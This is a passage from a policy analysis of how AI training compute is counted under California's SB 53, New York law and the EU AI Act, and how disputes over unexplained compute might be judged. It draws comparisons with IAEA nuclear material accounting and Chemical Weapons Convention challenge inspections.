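| Recomputed activations | 2.7×10^25 | Excluded | Unclear |
| Synthetic data | 2.2×10^25 | Counts | Unclear |
| Legal total | | 1.03×10^26 | 8.1×10^25 to 1.30×10^26 |

SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. It does not mention synthetic data or exclude recomputation. Read literally, it includes recomputed activations, since the chips perform those operations during the training run. That alone brings the Californian total to 1.08×10^26. A developer could reply that the legislature meant to measure how much a model learned, and that recomputation adds nothing to that. SB 53 also counts integer operations, while the AI Act refers only to floating-point ones, so training partly in integer arithmetic would widen the difference between the two totals.

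California and the EU could therefore lawfully reach different totals from identical logs, and neither would be bound by the other's. An American court can stop a party from reopening an issue it has already lost, but only if the issue is the same, and the total under the Commission's guidelines is a different legal issue. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *SGL Carbon* (C-308/04 P, 2006), a cartel case, that the Commission need not take account of penalties imposed outside the EU. The developer could be fined in both places. Tax authorities negotiate a common figure under a mutual agreement procedure, but no treaty obliges the two sides to do so for training compute.

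The European Commission and California's attorney general both need to know how many chips ran and for how long, and each could use the other's published findings as evidence. The attorney general could also demand the developer's copy of its EU notification and quote it in court. The Commission would have trouble sending California the logs because of its confidentiality duties. A developer that reports to several authorities should state which definition each total follows, so that an innocent difference between totals is not mistaken for a lie.

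Conflict between California and New York is less likely because their definitions match. If a California court issued a final ruling that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, New York could probably hold the developer to that finding. But if the developer won, New York's attorney general could still try to prove a higher total, because the attorney general took no part in the California case.

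A developer would rarely dispute the same total in both the United States and the EU, because the thresholds are so far apart. Any model near 10^26 FLOP is far above the EU's threshold under any counting method.

### Proposals for an international judge

No international agreement limits training compute, but researchers and campaigners have published several proposals for one. These proposals would have quite different bodies judge a suspected breach.

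*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. Other countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from an uncertified country. Under this design, a national regulator would handle an unexplained gap in a developer's records. The international body would step in only if it suspected the regulator was failing to do its job.

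*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) proposes a commission to set and enforce the rules, along with an international tribunal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, with FLOP limits on training. A joint technical body would track chips and check how their owners use them.

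A tribunal would give an accused country the fairest hearing, but a large training run can finish in weeks, and governments seldom let judges decide questions of national security. None of the three designs seems to settle which side loses the dispute when compute cannot be explained, a problem nuclear inspectors have faced for decades.

### Unaccounted-for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Operators keep accounts, and inspectors compare them with measurements:

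material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

Recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material rarely match exactly, because every measurement has some error, so a gap does not prove a breach. In 2003 Japan disclosed that it could not account for 206 kg of the about 6.9 tonnes of plutonium handled at its Tokai reprocessing plant over 25 years. The IAEA treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb. After further study, Japan attributed most of the gap to waste and radioactive decay and reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kg. The IAEA did not accuse Japan of diversion.

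The same approach would struggle with compute. A country with one million H100s has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year. If 3% were unaccounted for, the same share as at Tokai, the missing hours at 38% utilisation would amount to

8.76 billion × 0.03 × 1.35×10^18 ≈ 3.5×10^26 FLOP,

enough for 35 training runs at the EU's threshold. Plutonium can also be weighed again, whereas a finished computation leaves only records.

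If inspectors suspect a breach, the IAEA's director general reports to its 35-government Board of Governors. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can refer a country to the UN Security Council if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", even without finding that the country diverted anything. The country therefore bears the risk of unexplained gaps. The agreement allows arbitration of other disputes but not of this finding.

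North Korea's nuclear case, like a dispute over reported compute, began with a declared figure. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, but inspectors' samples indicated several operations over a longer period. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the agency's Board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council, without inspectors having to establish the true quantity of plutonium.

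The Board can also choose not to act. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without declaring it. The Board expressed serious concern but made no formal finding of non-compliance, noting the small quantities and South Korea's cooperation. That may have been sensible, but a country's treatment then depends partly on how other governments see it. A board of governments judging compute reports would probably include countries whose own developers compete with the accused developer.

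### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member government demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours. The country may cover equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion by other means. The inspectors report their findings, and the Council decides whether the country broke the convention.

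Applied to compute, this kind of inspection would provide a right the AI Office lacks, which is to enter data centres, but the timing would need to change. A country can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive to let them into the site. Inspectors can watch for lorries leaving in the meantime, but that would not stop an operator from deleting a job database. A compute treaty would have to require copies of the logs, or at least their hashes, to be stored elsewhere before anyone made an accusation.

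No government appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government that did would risk revealing its intelligence sources, and would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing. When Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons had gaps and inconsistencies, a team from the convention's secretariat questioned the country about them instead, starting in 2014. By late 2024, 19 of the 26 issues the team had raised were still unresolved. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, by 87 votes to 15, but only after investigators had concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons. A gap in a country's compute records would come with no such evidence of harm, so governments might leave it unresolved for just as long.
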